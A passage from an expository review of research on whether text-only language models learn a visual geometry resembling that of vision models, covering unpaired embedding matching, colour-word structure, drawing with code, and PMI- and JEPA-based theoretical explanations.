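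Selection is unlikely to explain these results, even though they are the best from a large set of models. A random matching gets at least eight of ten categories right about once in 79,000 tries. Schnaus and colleagues had 32 vision models and 27 language models, which make 864 possible pairs, so the chance that at least one pair would do this well by luck is at most about 1%. Separating animals from vehicles wouldn't be enough either, because random matching within CIFAR-10's six animals and four vehicles would get two of the ten right on average.

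But the matches can be unstable. In one comparison of measures, DINOv2 and all-mpnet-base-v2 averaged 69.5% matching accuracy on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 24 points across random subsets of the pictures. Small changes in the averages could therefore change several matches, as in the cat and dog example.

Schnaus and colleagues then tested larger groups of categories from ImageNet-100 and CIFAR-100. They found accurate matches mainly for groups of fewer than 40. But they used the correct pairing to select the groups in which the two models agreed best. The results show that such groups exist, but don't show that anyone could find them without pairs, and they provide little evidence about a typical group of 40 categories.

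Accuracy fell as the groups grew, possibly because the models disagree or because the search missed the best order. The search could prove that it had found the best order only for groups of up to 40. Comparing the mismatch of the order it found with that of the correct order would help separate the two explanations, because better searching won't help if a wrong order has a smaller mismatch than the correct one.

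They also built a classifier that needs no labelled pictures. It sorts CIFAR-10 pictures into ten clusters, then matches the clusters with the ten category names. The best version labelled 51.1% of pictures correctly, but people still had to supply the correct names and number of clusters.

### Whole collections without pairs

Later studies match tens of thousands of individual photographs and captions instead of category averages. They alternate between matching the items using the current rotation and fitting a new rotation to those matches by solving the Procrustes problem. They take the photographs from one half of COCO and the captions from the other so that no correct pair is available.

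Matching the two spaces this way often fails. *From Pairwise to Collective* reports 105 attempts, five for each pairing of seven vision encoder versions with three text encoders. The researchers counted 68 of them as failures because, on average, more than 5% of captions ranked above the correct one.

They then combined the vision encoders into one space and the text encoders into another. This step requires no image-text pairs, because every vision encoder can process the same photographs and every text encoder the same captions. With the combined spaces, none of the 105 attempts failed, and the average share of captions ranked above the correct one fell from 0.146 to 0.0099.

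CKA between the combined spaces was 0.73, higher than for any single pair of encoders (0.48 to 0.68). The structure that several vision encoders share is therefore closer to the structure of language than what any one of them learned, probably because combining them averages out their quirks.

A failed match is weak evidence that two spaces have nothing in common, because the same encoders that failed separately succeeded together. Li and colleagues similarly found that none of the pair-free methods they tried worked, although a rotation fitted on pairs did. Those methods recovered the correct rotation when started from a slightly disturbed version of it, so the shared structure was there but the search couldn't find it from scratch.

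*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* tests several text encoders with DINOv2, using the method from *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, which needs no paired examples. The table gives the average share of candidates closer than the correct match, and the accuracy on new pictures. For ImageNet-100, an answer counts as correct if the right category is among the top five.

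| Text encoder | Candidates closer than the match | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-100, top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model trained on grouped descriptions | 0.018 | 86.0% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.018 | 83.4% | 47.6% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.043 | 70.2% | 45.4% |
| Next-word model trained on the same texts as the small model | 0.287 | 25.5% | 20.3% |
| CLIP's text encoder | 0.006 | 84.0% | 68.7% |
| Chance | 0.5 | 10% | 5% |

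The small model had the highest ImageNet-100 score apart from CLIP's text encoder, but Qwen3-8B's result is more relevant to language-only models. The small model's training relied on an image captioner, and all-mpnet-base-v2 was trained partly on COCO captions. Qwen3-8B learned from ordinary text, and it still scored almost ten times chance on ImageNet-100 when matched to DINOv2 without paired examples.

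The results also depend on how much unpaired data is available. With about 15,000 Flickr photographs and the captions of 15,000 others, the small model ranked the right caption first for 16.4% of 1,000 test images. CLIP's text encoder and all-mpnet-base-v2 scored 0.3% or less, close to the 0.1% expected by chance. A captioner that matched the two spaces without pairs scored 0.158 on Flickr, compared with 0.430 when the researchers fitted the rotation on 30,000 pairs.

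### From categories to whole spaces

Matching category averages tests only the directions in which those averages differ. Ten averages differ in at most nine directions, and a hundred in at most 99, while DINOv2-base embeddings have 768 dimensions. Two models could agree perfectly on the ten averages and disagree completely in every other direction. The averages also leave out the details of individual photographs, where much of the disagreement lies.

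Even the 64% on ImageNet-100 could be reached without matching much detail. If the map placed every picture in the correct group of eight similar categories and then ordered the names in that group at random, the correct name would be among the top five 5/8 of the time, or 62.5%. The real matches are probably less neat, but broad groups alone could produce such a score. Top-one accuracy would be more informative, and *From Pairwise to Collective* reports an average of only 19.6% on that measure across ten classification collections, even with the combined encoders.

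The COCO results cover many more items, but the two spaces could still disagree about details despite the low error. An error of 0.0099 among 40,504 captions means that, on average, about 400 wrong captions rank above the correct one. A few very bad cases could raise that average, so it doesn't describe a typical photograph. However, a map that reliably found the right kind of scene and ignored everything else could reach a similar score.

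These experiments are good evidence that vision and language models arrange common visible things in similar ways, and that researchers can sometimes find this similarity without any paired examples. They are much weaker evidence that the whole spaces are rotated copies of each other. A more demanding test would be to fit the rotation on a large collection without pairs, then use it to match individual photographs with detailed captions within one category, such as dogs of the same breed.

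All of these tests also use words and captions that people had attached to pictures. Schnaus and colleagues point out that an abstract concept such as "freedom of speech" may have no counterpart among images, so no rotation could match it. Most of what language models represent may be like this, and matching experiments on photographs cannot include it.

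## Visual knowledge in models trained only on text

Researchers can also test what a language model has learned about appearance without comparing it with a vision model. They can ask it questions, have it write code that draws a picture, or check how it arranges colour words.

A model can answer a question about appearance correctly by using a stored fact or visual structure. A stored fact is a single statement about how something looks, such as that flamingos are pink. Visual structure is a consistent set of relations from which answers that nobody wrote down can be inferred. Someone who knows how colours are arranged can say whether salmon is closer to coral or to teal without having read a comparison of the three. On familiar questions, a model with enough stored facts would give the same answers as one with visual structure.

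### How colour words are arranged

CIELAB is a standard map of colours in which distance approximates how different two colours look to people. Its three coordinates are lightness, position between red and green, and position between blue and yellow. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) compared this map with the vectors of colour words in BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three language models trained only on text.

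The colour names came from 51 people who had each named 330 colour samples. The researchers kept the 18 most common names and placed each at the average CIELAB position of the samples people had given that name. For the language models, they averaged each word's vector over the same set of simple sentences, such as "the skirt is red".

They then used RSA to check whether the two arrangements order the 153 pairs of colours alike. They measured this with Kendall's τ, the share of comparisons that come out in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. BERT's best layer scored 0.24, so about 62% of comparisons agreed and 38% disagreed. The score was significantly above zero, and shuffling the colours removed the effect.

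BERT barely improved on much simpler methods. FastText, which gives each word one fixed vector, scored 0.23, and counts of which words occur near each other scored up to 0.17. Both arrangements placed violet near purple, lavender and pink, but the order of colours within such groups did not match consistently.

Larger versions of BERT generally scored higher. From smallest to largest, the scores were 0.08, 0.11, 0.10, 0.16 and 0.24, and only the last two were significant. The comparison stays within one family of models, but it uses only 18 words.

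Abdou and colleagues also fitted a linear map from word vectors to CIELAB, with much higher scores. The maps for BERT and ELECTRA explained 76 and 78 percentage points more of the variation in colour than maps fitted to shuffled colours. These scores probably say little about how the models arrange colours. Each sample's vector was the average of the vectors of its names, weighted by how many people had used each one. A sample that 40 people called blue and 11 called turquoise therefore had the vector

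$$\frac{40\,b+11\,t}{51},$$

where $b$ and $t$ are the vectors of the two words. A matrix that sends $b$ to the average position of blue and $t$ to that of turquoise will place this sample about right, whatever $b$ and $t$ are. The people's naming choices supply the colour information, and even random word vectors could work.

The other results fit this explanation. When BERT received the colour words without a sentence, its average RSA score across layers was only 0.01, but the linear map still scored 0.73. Simple co-occurrence counts scored 0.70 to 0.72. A better test of the linear map would be to leave out every sample with a particular name and then predict where that name belongs.

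How people use a colour word in text partly predicted how well its position matched CIELAB. Words common in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" and "Black Death", matched less well, while words that often modify nouns directly matched better. Words that appear more often in statements such as "the banana is yellow" did not match better. This is weak evidence that the arrangement does not come mainly from explicit statements of fact, because a test on 18 words can easily miss an effect.

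In preliminary tests, Abdou and colleagues found no major difference between these text-only models and two models trained on text with images or video. Either text already supplies what this test measures, or the visual training did little to change how the models represent colour words.

### Learning colours and directions from a few examples

A model that knows how colours or directions relate to one another should be able to work out new labels for them from a few examples. Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested this with four sizes of GPT-2 and the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, all trained only on text. They define grounding as the ability to tie a word to its actual use in the world, and wanted to know whether such models could acquire it.

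The prompt represented each "world" as text. Positions and compass directions were shown as a grid of zeros with a single 1, so a 1 in the top right corner meant "northeast". Colours were given as three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue. The prompt contained labelled examples and ended with an unlabelled one, and the model's weights did not change.

Web pages contain many tables of colour codes, so GPT-3 could have memorized the answers. To control for this, Patel and Pavlick rotated the worlds. If the examples label the right edge of the grid "north" and the bottom edge "east", then the left edge must be "south". To answer correctly, the model has to use the relations between the directions rather than a memorized map. In a second control, they assigned the labels at random, which destroyed the relations too.

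The table gives GPT-3's accuracy. The prompt included examples of the correct word in other grids for "new grids", but not for "new words".

| Test | True world | Rotated | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions, new grids | 45% | 44% | 16% |
| Directions, new grids | 43% | 46% | 18% |
| Positions, new words | 28% | 27% | 13% |
| Directions, new words | 30% | 29% | 8% |
| Colours, new words | 23% | 21% | 11% |

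GPT-3 did about as well in rotated worlds as in the true one, so memorized codes don't explain its success. The GPT-2 models scored 14% or less on every test in the true world. GPT-3's larger size is only one possible reason for the gap, because it also learned from more text.

The colour result is less convincing than the one for directions because a model could get answers right by copying colour names from the prompt. The prompt always included the six primary and secondary colours, and an answer counted as correct if it matched any part of the name, so "red" was correct for "deep tuscan red". A model could therefore answer "blue" for navy blue by finding the labelled code with the most similar numbers. This method works equally well after a rotation and fails with random labels, so it would produce the same pattern without any knowledge of how colours relate. Patel and Pavlick report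 that exact matches were rarer but followed the same trend, which suggests that copying isn't the whole explanation. Their text also gives GPT-3's colour accuracy as over 40%, but their table gives 23%.

Directions are harder to explain this way, because the model had to produce words missing from the examples. But relations between direction words, such as south being the opposite of north, appear constantly in text. The experiment shows that GPT-3 could apply a few such relations to a grid of numbers, which is much less than knowing how a scene looks.

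### Drawing with code

A text-only model can draw a whole picture by writing code. *A Vision Check-up for Language Models* (Sharma, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) tested two versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which wrote programs in four graphics languages to draw simple shapes, 1,000 common objects and 1,000 scenes described by COCO captions.

GPT-4 may not belong in this test, because it may have been trained on images. Sharma and colleagues say they used GPT-4 and not GPT-4V, the version that accepts images. But *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) lists GPT-4 among models trained with visual input and GPT-3.5 among those trained only on text. Any images in GPT-4's training data could have influenced its drawings, even though it received only text during the test. The GPT-3.5 results are therefore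 better evidence of what models can learn from text alone.

To score a drawing, Sharma and colleagues had CLIP rank its correct caption among all the captions of the same kind. These scores had a correlation of 0.82 with people's judgements. The models could draw scenes with several objects in sensible places, including a birthday cake in the shape of a car. They did worse on scenes than on shapes, and their drawings often lacked texture, precise outlines and proper contact between objects. Every model had difficulty with digits.

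A car-shaped cake is probably rare in graphics code, so the model must have combined things it had learned separately. It could still have done this using facts found in text, which describes the parts of cars and cakes and roughly where they go. Those facts are enough to write a program that draws a box with two circles underneath and candles on top.

### Recognizing what code draws

Sharma and colleagues tested the opposite direction by asking people to draw objects and scenes in an interface that recorded each stroke as code. They then gave the models this code and asked which of five descriptions matched it.

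| Model | Objects | Scenes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) | 13.6% | 22.1% |
| GPT-3.5 (turbo) | 22.8% | 38.0% |
| GPT-4 | 23.4% | 21.2% |
| Chance | 20% | 20% |

With 162 objects and 113 scenes, random guessing would typically score within three or four percentage points of 20%, so only the 38.0% is clearly above chance. Oddly, GPT-4 did no better than chance on scenes, while the weaker GPT-3.5 did better than chance.

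Sharma and colleagues found that models sometimes failed to recognize objects they could draw well by writing programs. People usually find recognition easier than drawing, so this is evidence against the models having a general understanding of pictures. A model can write a drawing program by starting from the object's name and recalling its usual parts, but to recognize an object from a program, it has to work out where the strokes end up and what they form together.

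But the two tests also used different kinds of code. A model's own program might draw a wheel with one circle command, while a person's sketch becomes a long list of coordinates for wobbly strokes. The sketches were less typical too. A fairer comparison would have each model recognize its own drawings from code with the comments removed and every meaningful variable name replaced. If a model still failed, unfamiliar code would no longer be a good explanation.

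### Correcting a drawing without seeing it

Sharma and colleagues also gave the models their own code back, told them it did not accurately represent the object or scene, and asked how to do better. The models received no picture and no description of what was wrong. After 20 rounds, GPT-3.5's drawings were nearly as good as GPT-4's. Repeated revision also gave better results than choosing the best of 20 separate attempts, so extra chances alone don't explain the gain.

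The new details must have come from what the model had already learned, since the message supplied none. It's less clear that the model detected its own mistakes. The message was the same whether the drawing was good or bad, and the drawings often improved by gaining a few features at a time. Adding windows and headlights to a car would raise the score even if the model could not determine what the first version looked like. Researchers could test error detection by moving one wheel onto the roof and checking whether the model moves it back.

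### A vision model trained on written pictures

Sharma and colleagues then used the drawings to train ResNet-50, a standard image network, without labels. They blended about 80,000 drawings, six at a time, to make 1.3 million training images. They then froze the network and trained one linear layer on labelled ImageNet photographs to sort pictures into 1,000 categories, so only that layer learned from photographs.

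A second test was to classify photographs from 100 categories by their five nearest neighbours, which required no further training. The table compares the drawings with other training images.

| Images used to train the network | 1,000 categories, linear layer | 100 categories, neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| None, random weights | 4.4% | 4.3% |
| Fractals | 23.9% | 17.2% |
| Drawings, without GPT-4's | 33.6% | 22.4% |
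| All drawings | 36.2% | 27.4% |
| Shaders-21k | 44.8% | 43.2% |
| Shaders-21k and all drawings | 46.0% | 43.4% |
| Photographs of places | 55.6% | 57.0% |

The network still reached 33.6% without GPT-4's drawings, so the result doesn't depend much on whether GPT-4 had seen images. However, Shaders-21k, a collection of richly textured images generated by thousands of small programs, worked better than drawings of named objects. A network can evidently learn useful features from images that depict nothing in particular, which makes it hard to attribute the accuracy to knowledge of how things look.

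The gain from adding the drawings to Shaders-21k is more informative. It was 1.2 percentage points with the linear layer and 0.1 with nearest neighbours. This gain could still come from greater variety rather than from the objects in the drawings. Researchers could test this by scattering the same shapes and colours randomly across each picture. If the network did just as well, the arrangement of parts would not have contributed to the gain.

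### Separating layout from coding skill

A bad drawing can mean that the model doesn't know where things go, or that it can't write the code to put them there. Nedungadi, Oehmcke and Lüdtke (2026), in *Autoregressive Mosaics*, separated these two causes using eight open-weight models of 8 to 34 billion parameters, all trained only on text and code. The models drew on a 24-by-24 grid with six drawing commands that the researchers invented so that the models could not rely on familiar code.

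In the translation task, the prompt gave every shape's position, size and colour. The score was the average overlap between the requested and drawn shapes,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|R_i\cap G_i|}{|R_i\cup G_i|},$$

where $R_i$ is the area the prompt asked for and $G_i$ is the area the model drew for that part. A perfect match gives 1. The median was 1.000 for every model, so writing the code was not a serious obstacle.

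In the layout task, the prompt named a subject and left the arrangement to the model. Two vision-language models scored the drawings from 0 to 5. The stricter judge gave the highest average score, 3.57, to GLM-4 (32 billion parameters) and the lowest, 1.75, to CodeLlama (34 billion). Both judges ranked the eight models in the same order. Two human annotators also compared pairs of drawings. When they agreed on the better drawing and a judge gave the two drawings different scores, one judge matched their choice in 82% of cases and the other in 77%.

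Models with similar coding scores therefore produced very different layouts. Size alone didn't determine layout quality either, since the largest model came last and Qwen2.5-Coder with 14 billion parameters beat Gemma 2 with 27 billion. Everyday objects and whole scenes were the hardest subjects. The stricter judge scored five of the eight models higher on arrangements of several things than on recognizable objects and symbols. A coarse grid may explain this, because a bicycle needs finer detail than a circle above a square.

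The drawing language also affected scores, which rose by an average of 0.37 when the models wrote SVG, a common format for web graphics. This increase remained even after Nedungadi and colleagues reduced the pictures to the same coarse grid. They suggest that the models had seen more SVG in training. If so, some of the skill in earlier drawing tests may reflect familiarity with graphics files.

### Whether models plan the picture

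Nedungadi and colleagues also looked for a layout in the models' internal vectors before the models started writing. They divided the canvas into 36 cells and used a linear map to predict how often a model would draw in each one. For GLM-4 32B, predictions from the internal vectors explained 32% of the variation, compared with 12% for predictions from the words in the prompt.

Most of what the internal vectors predicted was a generic layout that other models would also produce. The researchers split each layout into a shared part, based on what the other seven models drew for the same prompt, and a part specific to the model being tested. For GLM-4, the internal vectors explained 55% of the shared part but only 0.5% of the model-specific part. Results for Gemma 2 27B were similar. Both models had stable habits of their own, so the model-specific part could in principle be predicted.

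The comparison with the prompt's words may overstate how spatial the internal vectors are. The baseline ignored word order, so it could not distinguish "a circle above a square" from "a square above a circle". A language model's vectors can distinguish these phrases even if the model has nothing like a picture of the canvas. A baseline that included these spatial relations would be a stricter test.

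In another experiment, the researchers kept the first part of a model's drawing program, changed the coordinates of the next shape and let the model continue. When that shape was the last one in the original drawing, GLM-4 kept drawing in 43.8% of cases if the shape stayed in place, and in 84.6% if it moved to an area the original drawing had left empty. For Gemma 2, the share rose from 2.5% to 41.2%.

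The models therefore respond to the positions of shapes, which appear only as numbers in the code. Nedungadi and colleagues conclude that the models keep track of the drawing instead of carrying out a fixed plan. But an unusual number might make a model less likely to stop even if the model doesn't represent the layout. Checking whether the next shape fills the resulting gap would distinguish these explanations better than counting how often the model continues.

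### What stored facts cannot answer

Tests that change a familiar arrangement best separate stored facts from structure. In the rotated worlds, relying on the usual direction of north leads to the wrong answer. A model is also unlikely to have memorized a half-finished drawing in which a shape has been moved. Both tests provide evidence of structure, but only in small grids of numbers.

Another good test is recognizing what drawing code depicts when the code has no helpful names, because the answer depends on how the coordinates fit together. Models performed close to chance on this test, apart from one model on scenes. Drawing a familiar object is much less informative, since a model may need only a list of parts and their usual positions. Questions about an object's usual colour are also much less informative.

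A stricter test would use an invented object. Researchers could describe a solid piece by piece, such as a cube with a cone on top and a short rod sticking out of the left side, and ask what it looks like from above. The correct answer is a square with a circle inside it and a bar on the left. The training text would contain no sentence about the object, and changing one part would change the answer in a predictable way. Asking the same questions about a teapot would show how much familiarity helps.

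### How people and models rate words

Xu and colleagues compared human ratings of about 4,442 words with ratings from four models, which received the same instructions as the human raters. GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained only on text, while GPT-4 and Gemini were also trained on images.

Seven of the rating scales, such as how exciting a word is or how easily it brings an image to mind, did not refer directly to the senses. Six asked how strongly people experience what the word refers to through a sense such as smell or touch, and five asked about actions with parts of the body. The models' ratings had correlations above 0.5 with the human averages on most of the first seven scales, and significantly weaker correlations on the sensory and motor scales.

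Xu and colleagues also checked whether a model agreed with individual people as closely as people agreed with each other. The table gives the number of scales on which they found no evidence that the model did worse.

| Model | Trained on images | Not sensory or motor (7) | Sensory (6) | Motor (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | No | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | No | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 7 | 4 | 2 |
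| Gemini | Yes | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Neither text-only model reached the human level on any sensory or motor scale, but the size of the shortfall depends on the measure. When Xu and colleagues combined the scales in each group and used RSA to compare the arrangement of words, the two OpenAI models scored only 0.01 to 0.03 lower on the sensory group than on the first group, but 0.20 to 0.22 lower on the motor group. The Google models scored much lower on both.

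Models trained on images matched people better on scales related to vision, and Xu and colleagues suggest that learning from images may be the reason. In a commentary on the study, *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) argue that language models can help separate what people learn through language from what they learn through the senses. That would require comparing models that differ only in their exposure to images. But GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in other ways too, and it also did better on scales unrelated to the senses.

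The ratings measure how strongly someone experiences something, such as a flower, by seeing it, rather than what they know about its shape or colour. A model could therefore describe a tulip accurately and still rate it differently from a person. In a later study described in *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, further training on some of the human ratings substantially improved a model's own ratings. Some of the gap may therefore come from how models turn what they have learned into a number, although the extra training could also have taught them something new about the senses.

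### Which text builds visual ability

To find out where visual ability comes from, researchers have to control the text a language model is trained on. In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on different mixtures of text. Most had 3 billion parameters and were trained on 30 billion tokens. The researchers then connected the models to an image encoder and trained them further on captioned images and questions about pictures. The first stage used only text, but by the time the models answered questions about pictures, they had been trained on millions of images.

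A program sorted the text into two overlapping kinds. Reasoning text included code, mathematics and science, while visual text named objects or described their features and positions. Accuracy on questions about pictures improved as the share of reasoning text rose, up to about 75% of the mixture. A small amount of visual text helped, but adding more soon made little difference.

The best mixture had about 60% reasoning text and 15% visual text, with an average accuracy of 32.7% across 16 benchmarks. At the same share of reasoning text, accuracy was 31.9% with 5% visual text and 31.6% with 30%. These differences are small, and Han and colleagues used the same random seed throughout, so it's unknown how much the results would vary with other seeds.

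Another experiment compared two models with 7 billion parameters, each trained on a trillion tokens. One used a mixture chosen for language tasks and scored 37.3% on questions about pictures. The other used more reasoning text and less visual text, and scored 38.6%. It also predicted text better and did slightly better on language tasks, so its gain on pictures might reflect a better language model in general.

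Han and colleagues distinguish reasoning about a picture from perceiving what is in it. Reasoning improved with the share of reasoning text for all three image encoders they used. Perception varied more with the encoder, and declined most when they removed training questions about what a picture contains. Among models trained on a single source, those trained on general web text did best on perception, especially for small objects.

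This suggests that much of the improvement from reasoning text is in how the model uses visual information after an encoder supplies it. Some of the improvement may not involve visual information at all, because models can answer some questions about pictures from the wording alone. Subtracting each mixture's accuracy without the images from its accuracy with them would show how much the text improved the use of pictures. Even the models trained most heavily on code rarely gave sound explanations. A language model judged 9.5% of their explanations coherent and reasonable, up from 4.5% without code.

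Han and colleagues also measured alignment with vision models before the language models had seen any images. They used mutual k-NN with 20 neighbours on Wikipedia captions and averaged the scores for DINOv2, CLIP and an encoder trained with labels. Alignment generally rose with the share of reasoning text, peaked at 75% and fell at 100%. The models had the same size and amount of training, so apart from random variation between runs, the text must have caused the differences.

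The rise is surprising, because code and mathematics contain little description of how things look. Han and colleagues propose that such text shares structure with the visual world, such as parts that combine into wholes, and that a model trained only on reasoning text lacks the vocabulary to connect this structure to pictures. The fall at 100% reasoning text fits the claim about vocabulary. The claim about shared structure needs a more specific test, such as training on the same code with its lines shuffled, which would preserve the vocabulary and remove much of the structure.

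## Why text alone might produce a visual geometry

Forks often appear near plates, both in photographs and in writing. Huh and colleagues think patterns like this can explain why a model trained only on text arranges captions in partly the same way as a vision model arranges pictures. If images and text record the same events, the same things occur together in both, and a model that learns from those co-occurrences should learn the same similarities from either source. They prove this for a simplified world.

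### Similarity from co-occurrence

The proof has five steps:

1. The world is a series of separate events, and some events tend to happen close together in time.
2. Every event has exactly one picture and exactly one text, and no two events share either.
3. A learner receives pairs of pictures, or pairs of texts. Some pairs come from events that happened close together and the rest are random. The learner has to tell which is which, a task known as contrastive learning.
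4. With enough data and a large enough network, the inner product of two vectors depends only on how often the two events occur together.
5. Replacing events with their pictures or their texts doesn't change how often they occur together, so both learners end up with the same similarities.

Step 4 follows from the learner's task. Let $P(a,b)$ be the probability that a close pair consists of events $a$ and $b$, and let $P(a)$ and $P(b)$ be their overall probabilities. If close and random pairs are equally common, the odds that a given pair is close are $P(a,b)$ to $P(a)P(b)$. The learner does best when its score for the pair equals the logarithm of these odds, which is called pointwise mutual information (PMI):

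$$\langle f(x_a),f(x_b)\rangle=\text{PMI}(a,b)+c=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}+c.$$

The constant $c$ is the same for every pair, so it doesn't affect which items are most similar.

An invented world has three possible events: seeing a fork, a plate or a tyre. The table gives the probability that each pair of events occurs close together.

| | Fork | Plate | Tyre | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fork | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
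| Plate | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Tyre | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

If forks and plates occurred independently, they would appear together with probability 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. The actual probability is twice that, so their PMI is log 2, or 0.69. A fork and a tyre appear together only a sixth as often as expected by chance, so their PMI is −1.79. A vision model trained on the pictures would put the fork near the plate and far from the tyre, and so would a language model trained only on the texts.

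In the proof, the learner has encountered every event many times. Real tests use photographs and captions that may be new to the models, so the models have to work out similarities from the content of each item, which the proof doesn't cover.

### Colours in pixels and in words

Huh and colleagues tested the idea on colours. For images, they used 300,000 samples to estimate how often two colours occur within 4 pixels of each other in small photographs. They placed the colours in three dimensions so that pairs with high PMI were close together. For text, they put 20 colour words into short sentences and compared the vectors from two text-only models, one trained to predict hidden words and one trained contrastively. The arrangement from images and the two from text all looked roughly like CIELAB, a colour space in which distance approximates how different two colours look to people. Fitting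 a linear map from words to colours had made some earlier colour tests hard to interpret, and this test didn't use one.

The argument predicts similar maps from pixels and words, but the two sources don't record the same events. Neighbouring pixels have similar colours largely because surfaces are smooth and light changes gradually. The words "red" and "orange" appear in similar sentences for other reasons, such as descriptions of fruit and sunsets. The match therefore shows that different kinds of co-occurrence can lead to a similar arrangement, and the proof doesn't explain this. Huh and colleagues present the maps as plots, without a score for how closely they agree.

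### What the information cap predicts

Step 2 fails for real captions in both directions, since many photographs can share one caption and one photograph can have many.

Suppose the text for both the fork and the plate is "tableware". The language model then learns from a smaller probability table, in which tableware has a total probability of 0.40 and appears with a tyre with probability 0.04. The PMI of tableware and tyre is still −1.79, because 0.04 is a sixth of 0.4 × 0.6. The model still separates tableware from tyres, but it can't learn that a fork differs from a plate.

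Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't hold when observations lose information. For such cases, they expect the limit on alignment to depend on each model's capacity and on the mutual information between the two inputs,

$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y}P(x,y)\log_2\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)P(y)}.$$

Here $P(x,y)$ is the probability that picture $x$ goes with text $y$. The invented world gives 1.37 bits when each event has its own text, and 0.97 bits when "tableware" describes both forks and plates. The difference of 0.4 bits is the information lost on average by not knowing whether an item of tableware is a fork or a plate.

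If there is such a cap, fuller captions should raise alignment, and in the caption experiments they did, up to a point. Once models have extracted everything the picture and caption share, further improvement should also stop raising alignment, which would fit the levelling-off on WIT-1024. But the cap may matter little for practical tasks. Huh and colleagues note that CLIP learns only what images and captions share and still does well on many purely visual tasks.

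The prediction is hard to test more precisely because no formula converts bits of mutual information into a mutual k-NN score, so nobody knows whether 0.16 is close to the cap for Wikipedia captions. Mutual information also counts every bit equally. A caption that gave only a photograph's file number would have the highest possible mutual information, because it would identify the photograph perfectly, but a language model could not learn from it which photographs are alike.

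### Gaps between the proof and real models

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), raise four more objections to PMI as the explanation:

- Co-occurrence may differ between collections of images and text. Most street photographs include the pavement, for example, but few descriptions of a street mention it.
- Models have at most a few thousand dimensions, while a full PMI table would cover billions of items. Inner products of such short vectors can match the table only if it has a simple structure, and the researchers know of no evidence that it does.
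- Models such as CLIP also learn how sharply to separate close pairs from random ones, which changes the best arrangement.
- PMI results apply to certain contrastive learners, and it's unclear what they imply for large language models and many image models.

The second and third objections count mainly against an exact match. Two models with too few dimensions could still learn the same main features of the table and agree on many neighbours. The other two objections are more damaging because they concern the models in the experiments. LLaMA and Qwen learn by predicting the next token and DINOv2 by comparing crops of a single photograph, so none of them is trained to recognize which events happened close together.

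### A theorem about training pairs

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, an October 2026 preprint by Randall Balestriero and Yann LeCun, deals with training on crops and on next tokens more directly. Balestriero and LeCun start from JEPAs, which learn to give similar vectors to paired inputs. In the version that their main proof covers, training looks for the encoder $f$ that solves

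$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x)-f(x')\rVert^2\quad\text{with}\quad \mathbb{E}[f]=0,\ \ \mathbb{E}[ff^\top]=I.$$

The inputs $x$ and $x'$ are a training pair. The conditions on the right require the encoder's output dimensions to be uncorrelated and have equal variance, which keeps the encoder from giving every input the same vector.

Suppose an image encoder and a text encoder train separately on pairs that connect the same states of the world equally often. For example, the text encoder trains on pairs describing a fork and a plate as often as the image encoder trains on pairs showing them. We can then replace every picture and every text with the state it records, and the two training problems become identical, so they must have the same solutions. Rotating all the vectors doesn't change the quantity above, so the two encoders agree up to a rotation.

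The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The world has a finite number of states.
- Every picture or text identifies its state completely.
- Training has unlimited data and finds the best solution.
- The training pairs connect the same states in both cases.
- The best solution is unique apart from rotation. Balestriero and LeCun prove this for the version above under a further condition, but not for LeJEPA, the method they used in their experiments.

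The theorem's assumption about pairs already contains much of its conclusion, since two encoders that solve the same problem will naturally find the same answer. Like the PMI proof, the theorem is hard to apply to real captions, because a caption leaves out much of what a photograph shows. Balestriero and LeCun say that none of their experiments meets all the theorem's conditions.

They also prove a limit on how far the encoders can differ when their pairs only partly match. In 300 simulated worlds, the actual difference was never more than 18% of that limit, so the limit is too loose to give much idea of how well two real models should align.

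### Why next-token prediction should align only partly

The theory is more informative about which pairs help. A caption reflects the scene and its author's choice of words, while a photograph reflects the scene and the camera's position. Two captions of the same scene by different people share only the scene. Two altered copies of one caption also share its wording, so an encoder trained to match them may use some of its dimensions for wording, and no rotation can match those dimensions to anything in an image.

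Next-token prediction pairs the beginning of a text with its continuation. Both parts have the same author and style, so Balestriero and LeCun expect language models to use dimensions to represent these too. Next-token prediction can also link two separate texts when the same word follows both. For example, "wave" could follow both "She paddled out towards the" and "he dived under the". But such links are narrow, and common words such as "of" link texts about unrelated scenes. Connecting many descriptions of similar scenes this way would take a lot of text, which could be why language models align with vision models mostly as they scale up.

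This part is a prediction rather than a proof, because next-token prediction doesn't meet the conditions of their theorems. They do prove that a perfect next-token predictor's vectors can be stretched by any invertible matrix, as long as the output layer compensates. Stretching can change which items are nearest to each other, so two perfect predictors could give the same probabilities but have different neighbours. Good prediction alone therefore doesn't guarantee a visual geometry.

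### The training comparison

Balestriero and LeCun trained two sets of text encoders. The Flickr encoders have 33 million parameters and learned from captions written by people, while the web encoders have 109 million and learned from the texts accompanying 940 million images. Within each set, the encoders are the same size and learned from the same texts, but with different kinds of pairs. The researchers measured the encoders' alignment with DINOv2 by mutual k-NN with ten neighbours.

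| Training | Flickr captions | Web texts, tested on WIT-1024 |
|---|---|---|
| Match different texts of one image | 0.232 | 0.184 |
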